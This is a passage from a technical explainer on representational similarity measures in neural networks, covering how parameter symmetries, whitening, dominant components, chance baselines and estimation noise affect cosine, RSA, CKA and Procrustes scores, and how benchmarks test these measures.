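The first two classes barely constrain the hidden layer. A least-squares solution keeps the overall map $W_2W_1$ small, but $Q$ doesn't change that map, so this doesn't restrict $Q$. The hidden layer can also carry information about the input that the output ignores, and this information affects the similarities. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this freedom with a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights for which the items' hidden vectors, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The network still answered correctly, but its similarity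 matrix no longer reflected the hierarchy.

The other two classes penalise each layer separately, which removes the freedom to stretch. Suppose one hidden coordinate contributes $a^2$ to the first term and its outgoing weights contribute $b^2$ to the second. After stretching by $s$, the total is $s^2a^2+b^2/s^2$, which is smallest only when $s^2=b/a$. The hidden layer can still be rotated or reflected, but this doesn't change dot products.

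The two unique matrices differ. In the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm matrix follows the hierarchy, while the minimum weight-norm matrix mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and get an RSA score below 1, even though the training data fully determine each network's matrix.

Braun and colleagues then asked why a system would end up with a task-specific matrix. Doing well on new data isn't a sufficient reason, because performance depends only on the overall map, $W_2W_1$. Tolerance of input noise isn't sufficient either. The extra error this noise causes is proportional to $\|W_2W_1\|^2$, so every least-squares solution tolerates it equally well, however its hidden activations are arranged.

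When the noise is in the weights instead, an error in the outgoing weights does more damage if the hidden activations are large, and an error in the incoming weights does more damage if the outgoing weights are large. Apart from constants, the expected error is $\|W_1X\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$, which is what the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. A linear network that tolerates noisy weights as well as possible must therefore have the task-specific matrix. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure to tolerate such noise, and not shared function alone, may explain why brains and artificial networks often have similar representations.

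### Networks with nonlinear neurons

Practical networks are not linear, and many use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image. This result is weaker than the linear one because the network's exact outputs could change, and so could its answers on other images.

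Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, considered only changes to a network that preserve its output for every possible input. They show that, in networks with one hidden layer, the changes they catalogue affect the activations in three ways: rescaling a neuron, duplicating it and dividing its outgoing weight among the copies, or adding neurons whose effects on the output cancel or are zero. An added neuron with no effect on the output still counts in the similarity matrix, and can dominate it if the neuron's activations are large enough.

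With enough extra neurons, a ReLU network can compute the same function and have an RSA score arbitrarily close to 1, or to −1, against any reference matrix. The reference could come from a brain recording or from a network that does something else entirely. The proof requires test inputs that are independent in a certain sense, which is typical when each image has at least as many pixels as there are images. For 92 images, the number in the RSA toolbox's demonstration, 4,185 neurons more than the function requires are enough. As in the linear case, choosing the solution with the smallest weights makes the network's own matrix unique under certain conditions.

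These results show what is possible but don't establish what usually happens. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for having an elephant in its similarity matrix, and when Braun and colleagues trained their digit network from small initial weights, its matrix was task-specific before they altered it. But the proofs do rule out inferring similar representations from identical behaviour without a further assumption about training. Similar representations don't imply identical behaviour either, because two networks can have identical hidden layers and use them differently. Researchers can also train one network to copy another's similarities, without constructing the weights by hand.

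### Cosines that depend on the training penalty

The cosines in some widely used models are arbitrary for the same reason. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies the linear models that recommender systems use. Let $X$ record which users chose which items, such as films. The model learns two matrices $A$ and $B$ such that $XAB^{\top}$ is close to $X$. Each row of $B$ is a vector for one item, and developers often use the cosine between two rows to judge how similar the items are.

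Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties:

$$\lambda\|AB^{\top}\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda\left(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2\right)$$

The first depends only on the product $AB^{\top}$. One can multiply each column of $A$ by any non-zero number and divide the matching column of $B$ by the same number without changing the predictions or the penalty. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of numbers makes the cosine between every pair of different items 0, so no film counts as similar to any other. Another choice gives quite different cosines but the same recommendations.

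The second penalty applies to each matrix separately, so the solution is unique up to rotation and the cosines are well defined. This penalty is the same quantity Braun and colleagues found for noise in the weights, and the first penalty corresponds to noise in the inputs. Steck and colleagues note that the first penalty often gives better predictions on held-out data, so a developer who chooses the more accurate model may be choosing the one with meaningless cosines.

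Steck and colleagues leave open whether their unique cosine is a good measure of similarity, since a cosine can be unique without being one. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. The item cosines looked very different under three reasonable rescalings of one trained model, and different again in a model trained with the second penalty.

The proof covers only linear matrix factorisation, where a model predicts using the product of two learned matrices. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, because different layers may have different penalties, but they do not prove this. A similar question arises in language models for the vectors that turn activations into word scores. The causal inner product is one proposed way to define a meaningful angle between these vectors.

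### Symmetries in the inputs

All of these changes stretch, copy or add something. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that a much more restricted change can also alter the similarity matrix. In their simplest example, the inputs are directions around a ring, and four ReLU neurons have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. The first neuron prefers the angle $\varphi$, the second $\varphi+90°$, and so on. For $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees, the activation vectors for inputs at 0 and 90 degrees are

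$$(\cos\varphi,\;0,\;0,\;\sin\varphi)\quad\text{and}\quad(\sin\varphi,\;\cos\varphi,\;0,\;0)$$

Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product, $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. It is 0 when $\varphi$ is 0, 0.25 when $\varphi$ is 15 degrees and 0.5 when $\varphi$ is 45 degrees. Turning all four preferred directions together can therefore change the similarity of neighbouring inputs from 0 to 0.5. A linear readout can still recover the input perfectly for every $\varphi$ if its weights turn too.

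Let $h(x)$ be the activation vector for input $x$ before the turn and $h'(x)$ the vector after it. In general, the similarity matrix stays the same for all inputs if and only if a single orthogonal matrix $O$ (a rotation or a reflection) satisfies $h'(x)=O\,h(x)$ for every $x$. No such matrix exists for the ring of neurons. Turning the preferred directions rotates them in input space, but ReLU sets half of each neuron's responses to zero, so the effect on the activations is not a rotation.

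The similarity can vary less when there are more neurons. If each neuron still responds to half of the ring, and the number of neurons $n$ is a multiple of four, the similarity can vary by at most $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$, which is 0.5 for four neurons, about 0.10 for eight and about 0.02 for sixteen. The variation returns if each neuron responds to a narrower range. Training can also bring it back. In one simulation, noisy training gradually moved 15 neurons into four shared directions.

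Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity between a network's activations for two rotated images correlated at 0.76 with how far its neurons' preferred angles were offset from a reference position, but reconstruction error had almost no correlation with the offset (0.03). The CKA between two networks fell steeply as their offsets diverged, with a correlation of −0.91. Someone comparing these networks by CKA might conclude that they had learned different things, when they had learned the same thing at different starting angles.

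The networks are equivalent only for tasks that treat every rotation alike. If a task treats upright images differently, the offset affects performance. Few concepts that safety researchers study, such as deceit, have an obvious exact symmetry, so the result matters most for vision and neuroscience. The result is a reason not to treat a low similarity score as proof that two networks work differently. Subtracting the similarities already present in the inputs, as Cui and colleagues did for image networks, doesn't in general remove the effect.

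### Hard tasks and matching neurons

An opposing argument is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions should resemble each other more. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called this the contravariance principle in 2024. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned the idea into theorems about networks of linear layers separated by ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

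They define two kinds of agreement between networks A and B at a given layer, using the values that enter the nonlinearity. Under weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns A's vector into B's for every input in the task, without losing information. Under strong alignment, each neuron in A matches a particular neuron in B, up to a scaling factor in the ReLU case. Strong alignment is ordinarily much harder to achieve, since weak alignment allows the linear map to mix all the neurons.

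The theorem also needs a measure of difficulty. A ReLU neuron counts as used if the task's inputs take it both above and below zero and the next layer reads it. The difficulty of the task at a layer is then $m$, the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that architecture can solve it. If A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and A's layer has $d$ neurons, then

$$\text{share of A's neurons with a match in B}\;\geq\;\frac{m}{d}$$

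For a layer of 1,000 neurons and a task that requires 800, at least 80% must match.

The proof for ReLU depends on the function's bend at zero. When a changing input makes a used neuron cross zero, the next layer's activations abruptly change slope. A linear map that loses no information can neither remove a bend nor create one, so if the next layers of A and B are linearly related, their bends must occur at the same inputs. Each bend comes from a particular neuron reaching zero, and two neurons that reach zero at the same inputs must be multiples of each other.

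This theorem assumes linear agreement at two layers. A second group of theorems derives such agreement by showing that if two networks agree linearly at their last layer, the agreement spreads backwards through the earlier ones, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". These theorems require minimal networks, whose layers contain no redundant neurons. They also have exceptions, but these form a set of measure zero, so weights chosen evenly at random would almost never be among them. Training doesn't choose weights that way, however, and whether it tends towards the exceptions is an open question.

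Versions of both results hold when the agreement is only approximate, but their guarantees are weaker and depend on constants that Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated for real architectures.

These results are consistent with the example of the stretched neuron. Strong alignment lets each ReLU neuron have its own scale, so a network with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) before the nonlinearity perfectly matches, neuron for neuron, a network with (3, 1) and (3, −1). The cosine between the two vectors is 0 in the first network and 0.8 in the second. Contravariance determines which neurons a network has, but not how large their activations are.

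Yamins and Nayebi prove that it doesn't determine RSA scores either. Their counterexample duplicates neurons. If nine copies replace the first neuron of the example, each with a ninth of the outgoing weight, the output stays the same, but the two activation vectors now agree in nine entries and differ in one. Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8, their squared lengths are 10, and their cosine is again 0.8. Two networks with the same distinct neurons in different numbers are perfectly aligned in both senses, but their RSA score need not be close to 1. The same is true of CKA.

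As a remedy, they propose removing the redundant neurons and weighting each distinct neuron equally before computing the similarity matrix. Under the theorem's assumptions, aligned networks then get an RSA score of exactly 1. The reverse inference is more secure, because a CKA very close to 1 guarantees that a rotation and a change of scale nearly turn one network's activations on the test inputs into the other's. The two networks may still use those activations differently.

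### Where language models have this freedom

A transformer differs in structure from a linear network or a simple stack of ReLU layers, and how freely one can change its activations without changing its function depends on which part of the network they come from. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list weight changes that preserve a transformer's function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes similar rescalings for the design that Meta's Llama models use.

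| Source of the vectors | Changes that leave the function intact | Do cosines survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | One rotation and one overall scale, shared by all layers | Yes |
| Output of a normalisation step with learned scaling | A separate stretch for each coordinate | No |
| Values inside an attention head | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries and keys inside an attention head | Any invertible matrix, but fewer with some position encodings | Not in general |
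| Hidden neurons of a gated MLP block | A separate stretch for each neuron | No |

Normalisation reduces the ways the residual stream can be transformed without changing the network's function. Before each layer, the model divides the stream's vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating the vector leaves this number unchanged, but stretching a single coordinate changes it by an amount that varies from input to input, so fixed weights in the next layer cannot undo the effect.

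Most cosines in safety research compare directions in the residual stream of one model. The stretching argument fails there, so a cosine of 0.8 between two deceit directions is not an accident of how the network scales its coordinates. This doesn't show that the cosine measures anything about deceit. The scaling objection still holds for vectors taken from inside attention heads or MLP blocks, where the opening example applies almost unchanged.

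LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, first subtracts the average of a vector's entries. In models that use it, adding the same amount to every entry doesn't affect the model's output, but it can change the cosine between two vectors. Subtracting each vector's average before computing the cosine solves this problem.

Li and Shen's list also covers only certain kinds of exact change. Other changes might leave a model's behaviour nearly the same, and the list doesn't show that two separately trained models will have similar activations. Showing that requires something like minimal weights or contravariance, and language models only partly meet the assumptions behind each.

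Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which pushes weights towards smaller values. This favours solutions like the minimum weight-norm ones, but developers don't train large models until the weights are as small as the model's function allows. The theorems that give a unique matrix under minimum norms are also about networks with a single hidden layer.

Yamins and Nayebi extend their results to transformers whose MLP blocks use ReLU or softplus. They find that individual neurons in these blocks should match across models, and that attention heads should match except for internal differences that don't affect their output. In the residual stream, only linear agreement should spread from layer to layer, so individual coordinates needn't match. But Llama-style models use gated MLP blocks, which multiply two sets of values, so the argument about bends would need to be adapted.

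Researchers disagree most about redundancy. Theiss and colleagues argue that contravariance need not hold in networks with more neurons than they need, because developers make models larger as tasks get harder, and so the number of possible implementations may never shrink. Yamins and Nayebi respond to this kind of worry by arguing that $m$ should be compared with the width of a layer, not with the total number of parameters. They expect the ratio to be moderate or high in language models, because predicting text is a very broad task and larger models keep getting better at it.

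The improvement with size is only indirect evidence. It shows that the extra neurons are useful, but $m$ counts only the neurons that every solution needs. A model might use nearly all of its neurons and still be one of many different networks that could perform the task equally well. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating the ratio by pruning neurons or by retraining models with narrower layers, but so far they have only said what they expect it to be and have not measured it.

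There is some evidence that separately trained language models are more alike than their behaviour requires. Yamins and Nayebi cite Christopher Wolfram and Aaron Schein's 2025 comparison of several dozen open models, in which layers at similar relative depths had similar patterns of similarity. Averaging the weights of separately trained models normally ruins them, but Li and Shen first optimised rotations and other function-preserving changes for both models. Blends of two 160-million-parameter models then predicted text almost as well as the originals, while blends of models with billions of parameters did somewhat worse. Much of the apparent difference between the small models was therefore a difference in coordinates. But Li and Shen chose the changes to make the blends work, and they didn't test whether any particular concept had the same direction in both models.

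## Choosing a similarity measure and a baseline

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), from both gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. Both values are correct. The first is high because the vectors share a large component, and subtracting the average removes it, leaving only their differences.

Researchers make several choices like this before they report a similarity, and they then need a baseline to compare it with. A cosine of 0.1 can be far above chance, and a similarity of 0.7 can be below the average for unrelated words.

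### What each measure ignores

Cosine ignores length, so it can't separate a faint trace of a concept from a strong one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measures by which changes to the activations leave their values the same. The table adapts this classification and adds rows for centring and whitening. Shifting means adding the same vector to every activation, and stretching means scaling some directions more than others.

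| Measure | Stays the same under | Changes under |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Rotation | Rescaling, shifting, stretching |
| Cosine | Rotation, rescaling | Shifting, stretching |
| Cosine after centring | Rotation, rescaling, shifting | Stretching |
| Cosine after whitening | Any invertible linear map, shifting | A different set of inputs |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, rescaling or shifting of either network | Stretching |
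| Procrustes distance, after centring | Rotation or shifting of either network | Stretching, and rescaling unless one normalises first |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Any invertible linear map or shifting of either network | Nonlinear changes |

Centring subtracts the average activation over a set of inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are chosen. Whitening also rescales the centred activations so that they vary by the same amount in every direction. If activations vary ten times as much along one axis as along another, a difference of 10 on the first axis then counts the same as a difference of 1 on the second. Whitening therefore undoes the stretching that makes cosines arbitrary in simple linear networks. But it also amplifies directions in which the activations hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise.

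Orthogonal Procrustes distance compares whole networks. It finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings one table of activations as close as possible to the other, and reports the squared distance that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_R\|Y-XR\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along its main directions. CKA uses the sum of their squares instead, so large components count for much more. Suppose a layer's activations have one component with variance 100 and a hundred components with variance 1 each. Deleting the hundred small ones removes half of the variance, but the CKA between the layer and its reduced copy is still 0.995. The normalised Procrustes distance, which ranges from 0 to 2, is 0.59. A concept that accounts for little of the variance can therefore disappear from a network with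 almost no effect on its CKA score.

The more differences a measure ignores, the more easily two networks score as similar. Yao and colleagues cite a result from Kornblith and colleagues that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map generally gives any two networks the same score if each network has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs.

Yao and colleagues also warn against treating a probe's weights and a difference-of-means direction as the same kind of object just because both are lists of $d$ numbers. If we stretch the first axis by a factor of 3, the direction (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), while a probe with weights (1, 1) needs weights (1/3, 1) to give the same scores. The cosine between the two falls from 1 to 0.6, although the probe's score for the direction is still 2. Comparing them by cosine therefore requires a reason to prefer one geometry over another.

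### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose such a reason. They start from how a language model chooses its next word. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the model's final vector for the text $x$, and let $\gamma(y)$ be the unembedding vector of the word $y$, its row in the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns their dot products into probabilities:

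$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\!\big(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\big)$$

For any invertible matrix $A$ and any vector $\beta$, replacing $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)+\beta$ and $\lambda(x)$ with $(A^{-1})^{\top}\lambda(x)$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the two matrices cancel and $\beta$ adds the same amount to every word's score. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it gives no reason to expect Euclidean angles between unembedding vectors to reflect meaning. Normalisation rules out most of these changes in a finished transformer, but the angles are still only the ones that training happened to produce.

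Park and colleagues therefore choose the geometry by a principle about concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary them freely and independently. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not, since a word cannot do both. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all separable concepts orthogonal. The version they use in their experiments is

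$$\langle\bar\gamma_W,\bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C=\bar\gamma_W^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z$$

where $\bar\gamma_W$ is the direction that differences such as "queen" minus "king" have in common, and $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening. Replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma+\beta$ turns the covariance into $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^{\top}$, and the $A$s cancel, so every equivalent version of the model gives the same answer.

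The formula assumes that when a word is picked at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any separable concept. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, should barely help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This need only hold for the vocabulary; in ordinary text, French passages might well mention men more often. The assumption still leaves $d$ numbers free, one for each dimension, and Park and colleagues set them to the simplest values without claiming a principle for the choice.

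The inner product also relates probes to interventions. In this framework, $\bar\gamma_W$ works like a probe, and adding a separate direction $\bar\lambda_W$ to the model's final vector changes the concept. Multiplying $\bar\gamma_W$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives $\bar\lambda_W$.

This solution covers few of the concepts that matter for safety, because it requires pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and deceit has the same problem. The softmax argument is also about the model's last step. Researchers can whiten activations from a middle layer, where they usually look for concepts like deceit, but the argument doesn't show that the resulting angles are the right ones.

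### How close to a right angle chance comes

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal. To see why, take two independent random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Each coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of $1/d$, since the squares must add up to 1. The product of two matching coordinates then has a variance of $1/d^2$, and the cosine is the sum of $d$ such products, so its variance is $1/d$ and its standard deviation is

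$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

For random vectors in $d=5{,}120$ dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.014, and about 95% of pairs have cosines between −0.028 and 0.028. In the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, the standard deviation is 0.011. Random vectors would practically never have a cosine of 0.8, but they usually have cosines near 0, so near-orthogonality is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

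*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) challenges a result from Park and colleagues. In a follow-up to their work on the causal inner product, Park and colleagues had reported that, after whitening, related categories such as "animal" and "mammal" formed orthogonal directions and tidy geometric shapes. Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on emotions and found that words for joy were about as orthogonal to sadness as the animal categories had been to each other, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. They found the same pattern with made-up categories of random objects, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with an untrained unembedding matrix.

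Whitening contributes to this result. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented system of categories would then satisfy the theorems. Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be orthogonal, but whitening still brings them closer to it.

Near-orthogonality can still be informative if researchers study the exceptions. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the causal inner product to 28 contrasts between eight European languages, such as English to French, in three open models. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. They acknowledge that high dimension can produce this after whitening, so they examined the pairs that did overlap and found that these followed known relationships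 between languages. High dimension alone doesn't explain that pattern, but the directions come from pairs of translated words, so shared spelling might. They also report that the languages of a family form a simplex, a shape like a triangle or a pyramid with one language at each corner. This is weaker evidence, since Golechha and colleagues also got simplices from their random objects.

Whitening can also hide real relationships. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed directions for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "ring" in several open models. Each direction was the average activation for texts about one concept minus the average over all the concepts. Every group is a monoid, so "monoid" is the parent concept of "group". With these centred directions, texts about a structure scored 0.73 to 0.81 times as high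 on its parent concept as the parent's own texts, and texts about unrelated structures scored about zero. Gangloff also tried the whitened estimator from the follow-up to Park and colleagues, and the results imply a cosine of only about 0.09 between a structure and its parent, compared with 0.02 for unrelated structures.

### When one component dominates

The opposite problem is a high cosine that reflects something every input has in common. Suppose two vectors share a component of length $c$, and the remainder of each has length $r$ and is orthogonal both to the shared component and to the other vector's remainder. Then

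$$\cos=\frac{c^2}{c^2+r^2}$$

If two activation vectors share a component ten times as long as the remainder specific to each input, their cosine is 0.99 even when the remainders are unrelated.

A single token can have this effect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared how four models represent pairs of words, at first by averaging the activations over all of a text's tokens. In the models that read from left to right, almost any two words then had a cosine near 1.000, including words paired at random. Such models often have enormous activations at the first token, whatever that token is, and these dominated the average. Cárdenas Piepereit fixed this by leaving out the first token.

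A few coordinates that are large for every input have the same effect, and so does a shared baseline. If researchers subtract the average for one set of neutral texts from the averages for texts about two different concepts, both resulting directions contain the negative of the neutral average. If the three averages are unrelated and equally long, $c$ and $r$ are equal and the cosine is 0.5. In practice, when every mathematical concept had the same comparison texts, Gangloff found an average cosine between concepts of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model and the comparison texts. After centring on all the concepts, the average cosine was 0, and the directions were better at picking out texts about their own concepts.

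Much of the component that centring removed reflected what mathematical texts have in common. A cosine of 0.75 between "ring" and "tree" correctly indicates that both are mathematical, but it does not show that the model represents them as especially close. Whether to centre, and on what, therefore depends on the claim. The same applies to two directions for deceit computed using the same set of honest replies.

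It also helps to see how much each axis contributes to a cosine. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) rotated 300-dimensional word vectors to make their coordinates as statistically independent as possible, which often gives each axis a recognisable meaning. They could then split a cosine by axis, since it is a sum of products, one for each axis. "Ultraviolet" and "light" had a cosine of 0.485, of which 0.296 came from an axis for words about the spectrum and 0.030 from one for chemistry. With random vectors, a single product would have a standard deviation of about 0.003. One axis dominates here too, but for a reason related to the words' meaning. In a different rotation, the same total was spread thinly over many axes, so how informative the breakdown is depends on the axes.

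### Baselines stricter than random vectors

The value $1/\sqrt d$ applies to vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations favor some directions over others. If nearly all the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, the standard deviation of a chance cosine is $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, however many dimensions the model has. Ying and colleagues' data on true and false statements had fewer than 100 effective dimensions. A cosine of 0.15 between two directions from such data might therefore be due to chance, even though it would be 14 standard deviations above 0 if the standard deviation were $1/\sqrt d$.

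A better baseline applies the same procedure to material that lacks the relationship in question. In one layer of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, Cárdenas Piepereit found an average similarity of 0.689 for synonyms, lower than the 0.805 average for random pairings.

Comparing a small cosine with the cosines for specific alternatives can reveal a relationship. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the cosine between Gangloff's direction for an emotion and the direction that most raises the model's score for that emotion's name averaged only 0.09. But for emotions with single-token names, the correct name had the highest cosine out of 12 candidates 78% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

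Untrained networks are a useful baseline for CKA and Procrustes. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the trained models Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, then compared versions of both with random weights.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes (as a similarity) | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Measured by CKA and Procrustes, the models were far more similar before training than after. Mutual nearest neighbours, which compares only which words each model places closest to one another, gave the expected result that the trained models were more similar. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA and Procrustes results to a few very large coordinates in the trained models, which affect those two measures much more than they affect the ranking of neighbours.

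The small number of words probably contributed to the high scores of the untrained networks. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how CKA approaches 1, even for unrelated random data, as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs. With $n$ inputs and $p$ dimensions in each network, random numbers give a CKA of roughly

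$$\frac{p}{p+n}$$

With 100 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, the CKA between two networks whose activations are random vectors is 0.99. In so many dimensions, random vectors for different inputs are almost at right angles, so both networks' similarity matrices are close to the identity matrix, and hence to each other. A debiased version of CKA, which runs from −1 to 1, corrects for this.

The most demanding baseline for a claim about concepts is one that could explain the similarity without the model. Gangloff built a second set of concept directions using only the frequencies of words and word pairs in the texts. In the language models, the directions for two mathematical structures became steadily less similar as the number of steps between their definitions increased. The directions built from word statistics showed the same trend, and no trend remained in the models after Gangloff subtracted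 what the word statistics predicted. The models may well represent how these concepts are related, but these similarities are not evidence that they do, because word statistics alone account for the trend.

### Noise and drift between layers

A low cosine can also be misleading because researchers estimate directions from a limited number of texts. Split-half reliability measures this effect by estimating a direction separately from each half of the texts and comparing the two estimates. Gangloff's concept directions, each estimated from 35 to 90 texts, had a reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers.

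If the errors in two estimates are independent, the cosine one observes is roughly

$$\cos_{\text{observed}}\approx\cos_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{r_1r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two estimates. With a reliability of 0.70 on both sides, two identical directions would have an expected cosine of 0.70, and two with a true cosine of 0.8 would appear to have one of 0.56. Someone who read 0.56 as a sign of two largely separate concepts would be mistaking noise for a difference. More data reduces the problem, since doubling the number of texts would raise a reliability of 0.70 to about 0.82.

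When two estimates use the same texts, their errors are not independent. Gangloff followed each concept's direction from layer to layer and found a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between neighbouring layers. This is higher than the reliability of the estimates seems to allow, because the quirks of the texts carry over between layers along with the concept. The similarity decayed over 10 or 11 layers.

To test whether the model gradually transforms its concept of a ring, Gangloff made 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. Their directions had the same cosines between neighbouring layers as the ring direction and decayed at the same rate. The drift is therefore a property of the residual stream and is not evidence about particular concepts. A cosine of 0.9 between neighbouring layers is not evidence that a concept persists either, since directions that stand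 for no concept also reach it.

The relations between concepts changed much less. The tables of pairwise concept similarities had RSA scores of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. Much of the drift was also common to all concepts. A single rotation fitted to three quarters of the concepts predicted the directions of the remaining quarter four layers later with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91. Assuming no change gave 0.58 to 0.79. Shared noise may have inflated both results, because the texts were the same at every layer.

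### Tests of the measures themselves

To find out which measure works best, researchers need cases where they already know how similar two networks are. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used what networks can do as the reference, arguing that a good measure should respond to changes that affect a network's abilities and ignore changes that don't.

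Ding and colleagues began with copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training and behaved much alike. A weighted version of CCA failed to reflect this similarity. It rated the seventh layers of two copies as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did better. Next, they took BERT's last layer and deleted its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, starting with the smallest. For each measure, they recorded when the deletions produced a bigger change than the difference between two copies, and how accurately a probe could then tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

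| Measure | Components deleted before the measure reacted | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA changed only after most of what the probe relied on was gone, which is expected because CKA gives large components so much weight.

Ding and colleagues assembled 30,480 examples from language and image networks. They checked whether pairs of representations that a measure rated as more different also differed more in probe accuracy, or in accuracy on data unlike the training data. Procrustes, a much older measure that researchers had often overlooked, did consistently well. But on one set of networks that differed in how they handled unfamiliar data, no measure did significantly better than chance.

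CKA scores are also easy to manipulate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures, describes how Davari and colleagues took two identical sets of activations and moved a single input's vector in one of them. The CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before. A point far enough from the others contributes nearly all of the sum of squared entries in the similarity matrix, so CKA compares little else. Davari and colleagues also altered several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on what the network did.

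The largest benchmark is ReSi, which Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built to test 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests take the networks' outputs as the ground truth. They check whether networks that a measure rates as less similar also differ more in accuracy, or in their individual predictions. The other four tests rely on how Klabunde and colleagues made the networks:

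- Some networks learned from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones.
- Some could use an artificial clue in the input that gave away the label, and this clue was more reliable for some networks than for others.
- Some trained on more heavily altered copies of the data than others.
- Within one network, layers that are further apart should be less similar.

In the first three of these tests, a measure does well if it rates networks with the same training as more similar than networks with different training.

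These ground truths are reasonable but debatable. For example, the accuracy test penalizes a measure for detecting a real difference between two equally accurate networks. Klabunde and colleagues themselves say that there is no general ground truth for similarity, because networks can differ in many ways. Each test rewards sensitivity to something different, so one measure is unlikely to come first on all of them. The 2023 survey reports a comparison in which no measure consistently outperformed the others.

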